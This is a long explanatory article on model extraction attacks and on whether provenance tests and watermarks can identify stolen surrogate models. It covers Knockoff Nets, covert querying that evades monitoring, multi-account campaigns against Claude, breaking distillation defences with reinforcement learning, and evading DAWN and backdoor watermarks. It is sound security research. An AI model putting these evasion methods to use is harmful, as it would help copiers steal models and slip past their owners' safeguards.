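# Can extracted surrogate models be identified whatever attack produced them?

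## What is an extracted surrogate, and what would make a defence against it generic?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine learning model by using the answers it gives. Companies that train expensive models often keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on their own servers and sell access through an interface. A customer sends a photograph or a question and gets back a label or a text. Each answer reveals a little about the model, so someone who collects enough answers can train a second model on them that does much the same job. The original is the victim model and its holder is the owner. The second model is a surrogate, and whoever trains it is the copier.

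*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated such attacks on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. Researchers have since extracted far larger models. In the lecture *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan, a computer scientist whose group has worked on the problem for years, lists image classifiers, translation systems and language models among the targets. Asokan also cites OpenAI's complaint that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT.

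Owners can rarely tell a copier's queries from a customer's, so much of the research now aims to establish afterwards whether a suspect model derives from the victim model. A procedure for deciding this is called a provenance test. Researchers don't yet know whether one such test could work for every kind of extraction without accusing developers who copied nothing, and the answer depends heavily on what "every kind" includes.

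### The extraction loop

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic procedure. The copier gathers a set of inputs, sends them to the victim's interface, and stores each input with its reply. The copier then trains the surrogate on these pairs, called the "transfer set", until it answers much as the victim does. Some copiers repeat these steps several times, using the half-trained surrogate to pick the next inputs.

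In Knockoff Nets, an attack that Atli and colleagues reproduced, the copier has no access to the victim model's training data and does not even know what its classes mean. The copier sends the victim 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, receives a probability for every class, and uses the results to fine-tune a publicly available pre-trained network. Atli and colleagues tested the attack on five victims, including classifiers of bird species, traffic signs and diabetic eye disease. The surrogates reached between 75% and 97% of their victims' accuracy. In an older lecture, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Asokan put the training at about three days on one graphics processor, at a cost of $120 to $170.

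Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is a standard technique called distillation. Extraction is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner. Permission doesn't affect the student's weights, so a provenance test can at best show that distillation took place. The parties still have to use contracts to settle whether the owner allowed it.

### How attacks differ, and what the surrogate inherits

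Attacks differ in the queries they use. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) classified 44 published attacks on image classifiers. About half used natural images unrelated to the victim's task, a third used the victim's own training data, 27% used artificial images and 18% used images from the same domain (some attacks used more than one kind). The choice matters because the surrogate learns the victim's behaviour on inputs similar to the queries. On other inputs, its behaviour depends on its architecture and earlier training.

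Oliynyk and colleagues measured the effect with 45,000 queries to a victim that sorts CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, into ten classes. A surrogate trained on the original training images gave the same label as the victim on 95.4% of test images. The figure was 91.8% for a surrogate trained on related images from another collection, and 74.0% for one trained on images from an image generator. A test may therefore detect little similarity if it uses inputs from regions the copier never queried.

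Instead of sampling at random, some attacks query close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the input can change the victim's label, so their surrogates copy that boundary in detail. *CITED* (2026), a defence for graph neural networks (models that take networks of linked items as input), uses behaviour near the boundary as its ownership signature, on the premise that extraction usually queries there. Knockoff Nets with randomly chosen photographs does not target the boundary.

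The victim's replies matter as much as the queries. A full list of probabilities includes the victim's ranking of the wrong answers, which a top label leaves out. For the victim that classifies 200 bird species, Atli and colleagues got a surrogate with 54.8% accuracy from full probabilities and 18.0% from top labels. Asokan's older lecture gives a smaller drop for the birds, from 70.9% to 42.5%. For the victim that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign, Atli and colleagues found a loss of under one percentage point. Giving only top labels thus makes copying harder in some tasks and barely harder in others, and in both cases it withholds detail that a test might later rely on.

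Generative models return much more than a label. A surrogate language model trained on a victim's texts learns the victim's habits of wording along with the content. If the replies include reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, the surrogate can learn those steps too. A copier can also ask the victim only to score texts that another model wrote. The surrogate then learns the victim's preferences without training on its prose, so it does not pick up any signal the owner has hidden in the wording.

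The copier can also choose a different architecture. *COPYCOP* (2026), another defence for graph models, assumes that a surrogate "may differ entirely in architecture and weights". An earlier test for such models compares embeddings, the internal vectors by which a network represents its inputs, and it applies only if both models use vectors of the same length. A copier can easily escape a test that needs matching internals by changing the architecture, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. When Atli and colleagues replaced the surrogate's network with one of another design, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 94.8% to 90.1%.

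The last difference is the copier's goal, which may be accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. Most copiers need only accuracy. This complicates provenance tests, because two good models will agree on most correct answers whether or not one copied the other. The victim's mistakes are better evidence of copying, but surrogates often fail to reproduce them. In three attacks where surrogate and victim shared an architecture and the copier had the original data, Oliynyk and colleagues found that the surrogates reproduced 95% to 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its errors. One victim got 639 of 10,000 test images wrong, and its surrogate repeated about 135 of those errors.

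A few attacks produce an exact copy of the victim model. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes a line of work that recovers a network's weights from its replies, first their absolute values, layer by layer, and then their signs. A surrogate that is functionally equivalent to the victim gives the same reply to every input, so it would also reproduce any secret behaviour the owner had planted, which makes it easy for the owner to identify. Identification is harder when the copier wants a good model and doesn't care whether it resembles the victim.

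### Provenance testing as a statistical problem

A provenance test is a hypothesis test. The default hypothesis is that the suspect is an independent model, one whose developer never used the victim's answers. The test computes some number T from the suspect, such as how often it agrees with the victim on chosen inputs, and returns a verdict of copying if T reaches a threshold fixed in advance. Two rates describe how well this works:

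- The false positive rate is the probability that an independent model reaches the threshold.
- The detection rate is the probability that a surrogate reaches it.

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement in this form, with a bound on both kinds of error. The detection rate also depends on which attack produced the surrogate, and the false positive rate on which models count as independent. *CREDIT* defines independent models as those trained from scratch on unrelated datasets. *GrOVe* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2023), the embedding test for graph models, requires only that no extraction took place. A model that a rival trained on similar data without extraction is therefore independent under *GrOVe*'s definition but is not covered by *CREDIT*'s.

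Three parties take part, and they know different things.

- The owner holds the victim's weights, its training data and the secrets behind the test, and may have a log of queries. The owner does not know the copier's architecture, data or training recipe, and usually has only black-box access to the suspect, meaning the ability to send queries and read replies.
- The copier has white-box access to the surrogate, that is, to its weights, and holds the whole transfer set. The copier may well have read the paper that describes the test, and lacks only the owner's secret. Before anyone tests the surrogate, the copier can prune it (delete some of its weights), fine-tune it or add noise.
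- The judge begins with no knowledge of either model and relies on what the parties submit, plus whatever access to the suspect the judge can obtain.

In his older lecture, Asokan describes how a dispute might run under DAWN, a scheme in which the interface deliberately returns wrong answers to a small fraction of queries so that a surrogate will learn them. The owner registers the model and the secret query-answer pairs with a timestamp. If a suspect model appears, the owner asks a judge to run the secret queries on it. This assumes that the copier has put the surrogate online. The judge must also consider that the accuser may be dishonest. Asokan says researchers have so far neglected this danger and concentrated on dishonest suspects.

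### An example with fifty secret inputs

Suppose a classifier has ten classes. Its owner sets aside 50 secret inputs, draws a random label for each, and arranges for the copier's transfer set to include those pairs. An independent model has never seen them, so it matches each secret label with probability 0.1. Over 50 inputs it matches 5 on average. The chance of 15 or more matches is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

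Pr(X ≥ 15) = Σ (from k = 15 to 50) C(50, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(50−k) ≈ 0.00007

With a threshold of 15, the judge would wrongly rule against an independent developer about 7 times in 100,000. A chance match is less likely when there are more classes, and the confidence measure in Szyller and Asokan's (2022) *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* also depends on the number of classes.

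The detection rate needs a separate calculation, which requires a guess about the attack. If the surrogate has kept enough of the secret to match each label with probability 0.4, it will match 20 on average and reach the threshold of 15 about 95% of the time. If the attack has diluted the secret enough to lower that probability to 0.2, the surrogate will reach the threshold only about 6% of the time. The threshold and the false positive rate are the same in both cases, so we can't infer from a small false positive rate how many copiers a test will catch.

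The figure of 7 in 100,000 also assumes that, for an independent model, a match on one secret input does not make a match on another more likely. Drawing each label separately at random guarantees this, however similar the inputs are. Otherwise, the figure can be far too low. If the 50 inputs were ten groups of five near-identical pictures, and the owner gave each group a single label, a model that matched one picture in a group would match all five. It would then reach fifteen matches by matching just three of the ten groups by chance, and the probability of that is about 7 in 100, a thousand times higher than before.

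The probability of 0.1 also needs checking. Many tests use the victim's own unusual answers instead of planted random labels, and an independent model may share some of those answers because it learned from similar data. If that raises the match probability to 0.2, an innocent developer has a 6% chance of a wrong verdict.

### Three senses of "generic"

A generic defence has to keep its detection rate high across a class of attacks at a fixed, low false positive rate, but it is hard to specify which class.

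A defence can't be expected to identify surrogates from literally every attack. An attacker could query the victim a million times, discard the replies and train on unrelated data. Despite the attacker's intent, the resulting model would be independent of the victim, so any test would flag it exactly as often as it flags other independent models.

A more sensible demand is that a generic defence cover every attack that yields a useful surrogate, since a useless copy does the owner no commercial harm. "Generic defence" has this meaning from here on. "Useful" could mean accuracy close to the victim's, or better accuracy than the copier could have reached without the victim's answers. Under either definition, a useful surrogate need not be similar to its victim. In one experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, a surrogate with a stronger, pre-trained network scored 96.3% on a task where its victim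 scored 91.8%. By their figures, it repeated only about a fifth of the victim's errors, so most of the errors that might have identified it as a copy were gone.

In the weakest sense, a generic defence works against every attack in a fixed list. Published results usually support no more than this, even where their wording is broader. According to Asokan's older lecture, the evaluation of DAWN covered two named attacks. *CITED* claims a defence "across all output levels", but this refers to what the interface returns and does not extend to copiers who stay away from the decision boundary. Asokan, whose group built *GrOVe*, rates it effective against high-fidelity extraction but "likely not" against low-fidelity extraction.

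*CREDIT* defines an extracted surrogate broadly enough to cover any model obtained through a bounded number of queries, and it proves a limit on how often its test misses one. The test measures the mutual information I between the embeddings of suspect and victim, roughly how much one set of vectors reveals about the other, and compares it with a threshold τ. The probability of missing a surrogate is at most exp(−2n(I − τ)²/C²), where n is the number of inputs in the test and C is a constant. If I is above τ, this bound becomes tiny with enough inputs. However, the theorem does not show that I is above τ for every attack that produces a useful surrogate. The evidence for that is experimental and covers two attacks, ordinary distillation and random querying in the style of Knockoff Nets. The test separated surrogates from independent models perfectly on CIFAR-10, which is a strong result for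 those two attacks.

Lists go out of date when someone copies a new kind of model. In *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021) extracted models that turn photographs into Monet-style paintings or selfies into anime faces. They then tried to protect the original models with watermarks, which are secret signals that an owner plants to recognise a copy later. They adapted the DAWN watermarking scheme by blurring, discolouring or writing text on 0.5% of the returned images. Traces of the marks appeared early in the surrogate's training and then disappeared, while the surrogate still learned its main task.

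Published work mostly addresses parts of the broader question. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of more than 100 papers, found "only scattered defence strategies that address isolated threats" and suggested combining defences to cover several attack models. Combining provenance tests, however, can increase false positives. If a judge accepts a positive result from any of ten tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%, an independent developer's risk of being wrongly flagged can approach 10%. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, also describe defences as fragmented and say that current theory cannot quantify the fundamental limits of extraction.

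Two doctoral theses from Asokan's group at Aalto University address this question more directly. Atli Tekgül (2022), in *Securing Machine Learning*, concluded that the dataset-tracing and watermarking methods it studied demonstrate ownership reliably only for large datasets with 30 or more classes, and only against copiers with limited capabilities. Szyller's 2023 thesis, as summarised in Aalto University's *Public defence in Computer Science, M.Sc. (Tech) Sebastian Szyller*, argues that detection and prevention cannot stop a well-equipped copier, so it turns to ownership verification. Asokan (2022), in a later version of *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, wrote that "open issues remain" about whether watermarks and fingerprints (traits that the victim already has, with nothing planted) can fill this gap.

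Even the fixed lists are hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) proposed what it describes as the first comprehensive threat model for attacks that train a surrogate of an image classifier, nine years after the demonstrations on BigML and Amazon. It also listed many open questions about how to evaluate such attacks. Until researchers agree on a threat model and evaluation methods, two defences that each report success against "model extraction" may have been tested against quite different attackers.

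## Why prove copying afterwards instead of preventing it?

In a 2025 lecture, Asokan judged that current ways of preventing, slowing or detecting extraction are "not effective" and proposed "deterrence as defense" instead. If owners can prove copying afterwards, fewer people should risk it. The argument has four steps:

1. Answers that are useful to customers carry the information a copier needs.
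2. An owner who monitors queries can't reliably pick out a copier, because a copier can send the same queries as a customer.
3. An owner who alters the answers enough to spoil them as training data also spoils them for customers.
4. Owners should therefore make copying provable, so that it becomes risky.

Asokan was also an author of the 2019 study by Atli and colleagues, which supplied early evidence for step 2. Besides the failure of prevention, step 4 requires a test that works and some way to penalize the copier.

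### Useful answers teach the copier

Asokan lists firewalled cloud services, secure hardware and computation on encrypted models as ways for owners to keep their weights secret. These stop someone from taking the weights directly, but extraction needs only the model's answers, which the owner is selling.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting conflict as a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher chooses outputs that keep the student's best result as low as possible while remaining useful to customers. The student adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. A defence tested only against a student that weights every answer equally may therefore look better than it is.

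Learning theory gives a rough idea of how many answers are too many. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control of them, includes a theorem that limits the number N of answers an adversary may receive:

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the tolerated error of a copy, δ is the tolerated probability that the protection fails, and c is a constant. Because ε is squared, an owner who worries only about copies with half the error can release about four times as many answers. The limit applies to all the answers a copier collects, so a quota on each account does not enforce it if the copier has many accounts.

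*OML* also proves that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against an adversary with unbounded resources and unlimited answers. This supports step 1 in principle, but real copiers have budgets, and the theorem doesn't show whether they can afford extraction.

### Monitoring the queries

Atli and colleagues built a detector for Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries a victim model with unrelated photographs. They trained a classifier to distinguish the kind of images the victim normally handles from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, and proposed using it to filter queries to the interface. It caught up to 99% of the copier's queries.

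That success depended on the copier sending a bird classifier pictures of things other than birds. Such a filter cannot detect a copier who uses bird photographs, which also make the attack more effective. Atli and colleagues concluded that no existing detection technique, including their own, applies in this case.

A copier may not need many queries. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) attacked text classifiers that consisted of a public pre-trained network and a private final layer. If the owner had left the public network unchanged, they could make a close copy of the classifier with a small number of ordinary-looking inputs. This case favours the copier, who already has most of the model.

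A single query to a large language model is even weaker evidence of copying. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of a copier's prompt. It asks for data analysis with transparent reasoning, and any customer could have sent it. Anthropic recognised the extraction because hundreds of coordinated accounts repeatedly sent such prompts.

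The owner has to look at many requests together, because a single flagged request is weak evidence of copying when copiers are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from a copier, and that a classifier flags 99% of copiers' requests and 0.1% of customers' requests. Out of a million requests, it will flag 99 from copiers and about 1,000 from customers, so roughly nine in ten flags will be false alarms. Whole accounts are easier to judge, since out of 1,000 requests a customer will get about one flag and a copier about 990.

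Copiers can blur this difference by using more accounts and mixing in harmless requests. Anthropic found one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. In the three campaigns it described, about 24,000 accounts produced over 16 million exchanges. That is an average of around 670 per account, which is not suspicious for a business customer. Anthropic still detected the campaigns, one while it was under way, so monitoring can work against large operations. But by then the company had already given out millions of answers.

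A copier might also avoid querying the victim at all. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, describes customers with valid accounts who sell their conversations, for example through a browser extension. The queries in such a collection are genuine customer queries.

### A theorem about monitoring

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer studied whether guarantees are possible for defences that try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if ordinary clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

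The main theorem covers victims whose function can be computed by a decision tree of polynomial size. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions about the input, and "polynomial size" means that the chart grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these victims can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness.

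The assumption is that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. A solver must find a secret string s of n bits. The solver sees many random strings a, each with an extra bit that records whether the number of positions where a and s both have a 1 is odd or even. Some of these extra bits are wrong. If they were all right, the solver could recover s from slightly more than n strings with school algebra, but nobody knows a fast method that works with the errors. Karchmer needs the "subexponential" version, under which the problem stays hard even for algorithms that may run much longer than polynomial time.

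The proof uses a technique called covert learning, from earlier work by Canetti and Karchmer. It lets a copier choose queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from ordinary ones, but whose hidden structure helps the copier learn from the replies. The copier can fix all the queries in advance, without knowing how the defence works.

The theorem strongly supports step 2, within limits. Some neural networks compute small decision trees, so the theorem also rules out an efficient observational defence guaranteed to protect every neural network. It doesn't show that a copier could efficiently hide the extraction of any particular image classifier or language model. It also covers only what an owner can infer from the queries, so it doesn't apply to the network addresses, payment methods and other account data that Anthropic partly relied on.

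Karchmer's framework also shows that a defence admitting only ordinary-looking queries can provably protect a function that is hard to learn from such queries. But a typical customer's queries are often good training data, so owners may not be able to rely on this protection.

### Altering the answers

An owner who can't identify copiers can give everyone answers that are worse for training. A simple way is to return only the top label, though the effect varies greatly by task, as it did for the bird and traffic-sign classifiers. Researchers have proposed subtler changes for language models, such as antidistillation sampling, which perturbs the victim's text so that a student trained on it performs worse.

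Researchers usually evaluate such defences by training a student on the altered text and measuring its performance straight away. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a serious copier would keep training the student. Developers commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its correct attempts more likely. In the paper's experiments, models trained with both methods did better than models trained with either alone.

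Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered text. They also did better than a model that had received reinforcement learning without distillation, so the copier still gained from the altered answers. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it made the teacher so bad that no customer would want it. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

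The recovery is less surprising when we consider repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.02 and k = 100, this is about 87%. A student that has learned a method but usually misapplies it will score poorly on a one-attempt test, yet reinforcement learning will give it many correct attempts to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raises success over many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then converts this into first-attempt accuracy.

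They also examined a defence that several companies already use, which is to hide the model's full reasoning and show customers a summary. With an open teacher, a student trained with the help of summaries was at first worse than one trained on the full reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the gap had essentially closed on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6 were also useful for training, but the researchers had no full reasoning to compare them with.

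The reinforcement learning experiments covered only mathematics and used student models of at most three billion parameters (learned weights), far smaller than a leading developer's models. The antidistillation result comes from a single small student. This evidence is enough to distrust any evaluation that tests only distillation, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would undo every defence at every scale.

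Javaheri and colleagues' more general argument is that a model's answers are dual-use, serving both legitimate customers and copiers. A mathematician and a copier may both ask for a complete proof, and leaving out steps harms both. Since customers can move to a competitor, owners have little incentive to leave steps out. The exception is narrow subjects where most customers won't miss the answers. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5, which reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity abilities.

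Some defences try to escape the trade-off by anticipating the copier. The owner trains several stand-in surrogates, then adjusts the victim so that they learn badly from it while customers still get accurate answers. Allouah and colleagues derive a related rule that suppresses the outputs most useful for distillation. These methods may well beat random noise, since they concentrate the permitted loss of quality where it most hinders a copier. Each defence still has to be shown to work against a copier who trains differently from the stand-ins or adds reinforcement learning.

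### What if copying becomes much more expensive?

Anthropic, which sells access to its models, has published the best recent evidence against giving up on prevention. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a count of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

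*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by Xu Chao (许超) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of protection. Anthropic restricts who can access its models' reasoning and how. Classifiers with a false positive rate below 0.1% block attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since late September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

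These measures have drawbacks. According to Xu, some developers had to update their software, and the classifiers still block some customers by mistake. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers. Still, a false positive rate below 0.1% burdens customers much less than the 10% loss of quality in the mildest antidistillation setting. Step 3 looks weaker for defences that restrict access to the reasoning than for defences that corrupt the answers.

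The figure may not accurately measure how much harder copying has become, because it counts only the extracted reasoning that Anthropic recognises as extraction. It may leave out copiers who have learned to avoid Anthropic's classifiers or who buy conversations from customers.

The larger uncertainty is how much copiers need the full reasoning. Xu reports an Anthropic comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. That gap is a good reason to guard the reasoning, but Javaheri and colleagues saw such gaps close after reinforcement learning. They note that an earlier Anthropic evaluation, from August 2026, tested students only after distillation. If the software comparison did the same, the lasting advantage of the full reasoning could be smaller than the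 scores suggest. Nobody has yet published the experiment that would settle this, which would test a large student on software tasks after each kind of distillation was followed by reinforcement learning.

Less data also doesn't mean a proportionally worse copy. In the *OML* formula, the achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. If that held here, a tenfold cut in data would multiply the error by about three, and a hundredfold cut by ten. Language models may not follow this formula, but diminishing returns are common in machine learning, and a copier who loses nine-tenths of a huge collection may lose mostly answers that repeat what the rest already show.

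Anthropic warns, in Xu's account, that copiers can turn to less protected models, so one company's defences may merely shift copying to other models. If every leading developer adopted similar measures, copying would become more expensive everywhere.

If this happens, extraction would still not be reliably preventable, since a determined copier could succeed, but that would matter much less. A copier chooses between extracting a model and building one independently, so extraction only has to become the less attractive option. For some victims' models, its advantage may already be small. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, questioned the common assumption that copiers save on both collecting and labelling data, and found that they often do not. For frontier language models the savings are probably much larger, so the cost of extraction would have to rise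 further.

The argument for proof therefore justifies, at most, using proof alongside prevention. But proof has one advantage even where prevention works well. Asokan suggests that deriving models from other models may become a desirable business, and points to OpenAI's distillation service. An owner who wants to sell permission to distil can't make the answers useless for training, but can still pursue people who distil without permission.

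### What deterrence needs besides a test

A provenance test deters nobody unless the owner can use it and act on the result. Four other things have to be in place:

- The owner needs a known suspect. A rival's public chatbot is easy to notice. A traffic-sign classifier inside somebody's car software is not, and an owner can't test every model in the world.
- The owner or a judge needs access to the suspect model. Querying a public interface is enough for some tests, while others require embeddings or weights, which a copier has no reason to hand over voluntarily.
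- There has to be a forum, such as a court or a regulator, with authority over the copier and a willingness to accept statistical evidence. Variant sorts the possible legal claims into three groups, one of them copyright, and separates users with valid accounts from users whom the owner has banned. Someone who bought answers from a valid customer may never have agreed to the owner's terms.
- The forum needs a sanction that outweighs the copier's gain and that it can enforce. A fine means little to a copier with no assets within its reach.

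The size of the sanction is partly a political question. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat from foreign models before locking in new restrictions.

The four conditions and the test itself form a chain, and a simple calculation shows how much gets lost along it. Let G be what the copier gains by extracting a model instead of building one, after paying for the extraction. Let S be the cost of the sanction, p the probability that a copier suffers it, and q the probability that an independent developer suffers it by mistake. A copier who cares only about expected profit will be deterred if

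(p − q) · S > G

The formula includes the probability q because developers who are likely to be punished even if honest have less reason to stay honest. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence as well as being unjust.

Suppose the owner notices half of all surrogates, gets access to half of those, and can bring half of the remaining cases before a forum that will punish proven copying. With a test that detects 95% of surrogates, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.12. Even if q is zero, the sanction has to be more than eight times the copier's gain. A perfect test would raise p only to 0.125. If the owner noticed every surrogate instead of half, p would double.

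Preventive measures that make extraction more expensive reduce G, the copier's gain in the same formula, and so reduce the sanction needed to deter copying. Mediocre defences combined with a mediocre chance of proving copying may therefore deter a copier whom neither would deter alone.

If the copier uses the surrogate only in private, p is close to zero. A company might run a copied translation model on its internal documents and never let an outsider query it. The owner may suspect copying from its logs, but it can't test the company's model unless a court orders the company to produce it. A copier might also want the surrogate only to attack the original model. Asokan cites researchers who extracted commercial translation systems and used their copies to find inputs that also fooled the originals, which they could do without offering the copies to anyone.

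Deterrence also fails when a copier publishes the surrogate's weights anonymously. The owner can then run any test with full white-box access, but still has nobody to sue. Nor can a verdict recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Damages can compensate the owner for lost sales, but they can't remedy the harm that Anthropic stresses in its October post, that copies of powerful models may circulate without adequate safeguards against uses in biology or cyberattacks.

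## Do watermarks in a classifier pass to every surrogate?

The deterrence calculation assumed a test that detects 95% of surrogates. For classifiers, a watermark seems a good basis for such a test, but every widely tested scheme fails against at least one attack. The owner chooses the watermark's secret, so they can easily calculate how often an independent model would match it by chance, and make that chance tiny. Getting the secret into a model that someone else trains is much harder, though researchers have found ways to do this for some attacks.

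### Secret inputs with wrong labels

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a known security flaw, the backdoor, to watermark models. Anyone who controls a neural network's training can make it return chosen wrong answers to a few chosen inputs, called triggers, and otherwise behave normally. A model's owner can plant such a backdoor and keep the triggers secret.

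Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract pictures, assigned each a random class, and added two of them to every batch of training images. The marked CIFAR-10 classifier gave the assigned class for all 100 pictures, while an unmarked classifier did so for seven. On ordinary images, the marked classifier was 93.8% accurate and the unmarked one 93.4%. A large network has more capacity than its task requires, so it can memorise a hundred exceptions with almost no loss of accuracy. The owner also publishes a cryptographic commitment to these trigger pictures, a sealed record that later proves the owner didn't invent them for the dispute.

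The scheme was designed to deal with customers who buy the model itself and pass it on. Such a customer can fine-tune the model, but the watermark largely survived fine-tuning when it had been included in training from the start. The formal guarantee is, roughly, that nobody without the secret can remove the backdoor much faster than they could train an accurate model. It does not cover an adversary who trains a new model from scratch, because that model can be accurate without containing the backdoor. Someone who extracts a model is in much the same position, except that the victim supplies the labels.

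### Why a new model doesn't learn the triggers

If none of the copier's queries resembles a trigger, nothing in the transfer set tells the surrogate what to do with one.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, work through a tiny example. A classifier receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "class 1" if they add up to more than 1. Its owner also teaches it to answer "class 1" whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. This network does both:

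y = σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1)

R replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ turns the result into a probability. On ordinary inputs the formula reduces to σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), as the task requires. With x₂ = −1 it becomes σ(x₁), which is never below 0.5, so the network outputs "class 1".

If a copier queries only ordinary inputs, the surrogate computes σ(0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1) on those inputs, almost the same function as the original classifier. But when x₂ is −1, the surrogate's output is at most σ(−0.04), just under 0.5, so it predicts class 0. The surrogate therefore lacks the watermark, even though the copier didn't try to remove it.

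The same thing still happens in new kinds of model. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (October 2026), Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues adapted the backdoor scheme to hyperdimensional classifiers, which are designed for small devices. These classifiers turn each input into a vector of 10,000 numbers and choose the class whose stored vector points in the most similar direction. The researchers planted 50 triggers in models for four tasks, with conventional neural networks for comparison. Two of the three hyperdimensional designs and all the neural networks learned the watermark well, matching about 48 to 50 of the 50 trigger labels.

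The copier then queried each model with ordinary data (a fifth of the original training set) and trained a new model of the same design on the top labels. Every surrogate failed the test. On the two ten-class tasks, surrogates of the neural networks matched 5.0 and 5.3 triggers on average. Chance gives 5, and the stricter version of the test requires 14. These surrogates still agreed with their victims on 98.5% and 91.6% of predictions on ordinary data.

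In the same study, the marks in those two hyperdimensional designs and in the neural networks survived when an adversary fine-tuned the model itself. That a mark survives fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that it will survive extraction. Better cryptography doesn't solve this problem either. *ChainMarks* (2025) secures a watermark with a cryptographic chain, and such techniques can make a claim harder to forge, but a surrogate can't learn a trigger that has no influence on its training data.

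The owner can give the triggers such an influence either by putting them among the copier's own queries or by making the victim's ordinary answers depend on the mark.

### DAWN: marking the copier's own queries

*DAWN* (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2019) took the first approach. It leaves the victim model unchanged, includes a few deliberately wrong answers among the replies, and relies on the surrogate to learn them.

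For each input x, DAWN computes a keyed hash, a string of 256 bits that looks random to anyone without the owner's key. It reads the first 128 bits as a number h(x) and marks the query if

h(x) < r · 2¹²⁸

where r is the share of queries to mark. The other 128 bits decide how DAWN shuffles the highest class probabilities, which puts a wrong class on top. Since everything depends only on the input and the key, a copier who repeats a query gets the same wrong answer, even from a different account.

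The owner registers a separate list of marked queries for each client. The judge tests one list on the suspect model and concludes that it was copied if the share of stored wrong answers it fails to reproduce is below a set tolerance. The risk of accusing an independent developer is calculated in the same binomial way as in the example with fifty secret inputs. Szyller and colleagues set the tolerance at 50% and allowed for a judge who tests the lists of a million clients. To keep the total risk below 2⁻⁶⁴, they needed 109 marked queries for a model with ten classes and 27 for one with 256. Depending on the model, that meant answering about 0.03% to 0.5% of queries wrongly, with a similarly small loss of accuracy for customers.

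The reported confidence of more than 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴ thus describes how rarely DAWN would flag an independent developer's model as stolen. Its detection rate comes from experiments with two attacks, Knockoff Nets and PRADA. PRADA starts from a few real images and generates further queries from them. All six surrogates reproduced 71% to 100% of the wrong answers, well above the 50% required.

### Where DAWN stops working

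Szyller and colleagues present DAWN as a "generic defense" for surrogates extracted by any attack, but their appendix contains a counterexample. A copier extracts one surrogate, then uses new photographs to extract a second from it. The first surrogate has memorised wrong labels for particular photographs but labels most others normally, so the second learns few of its mistakes.

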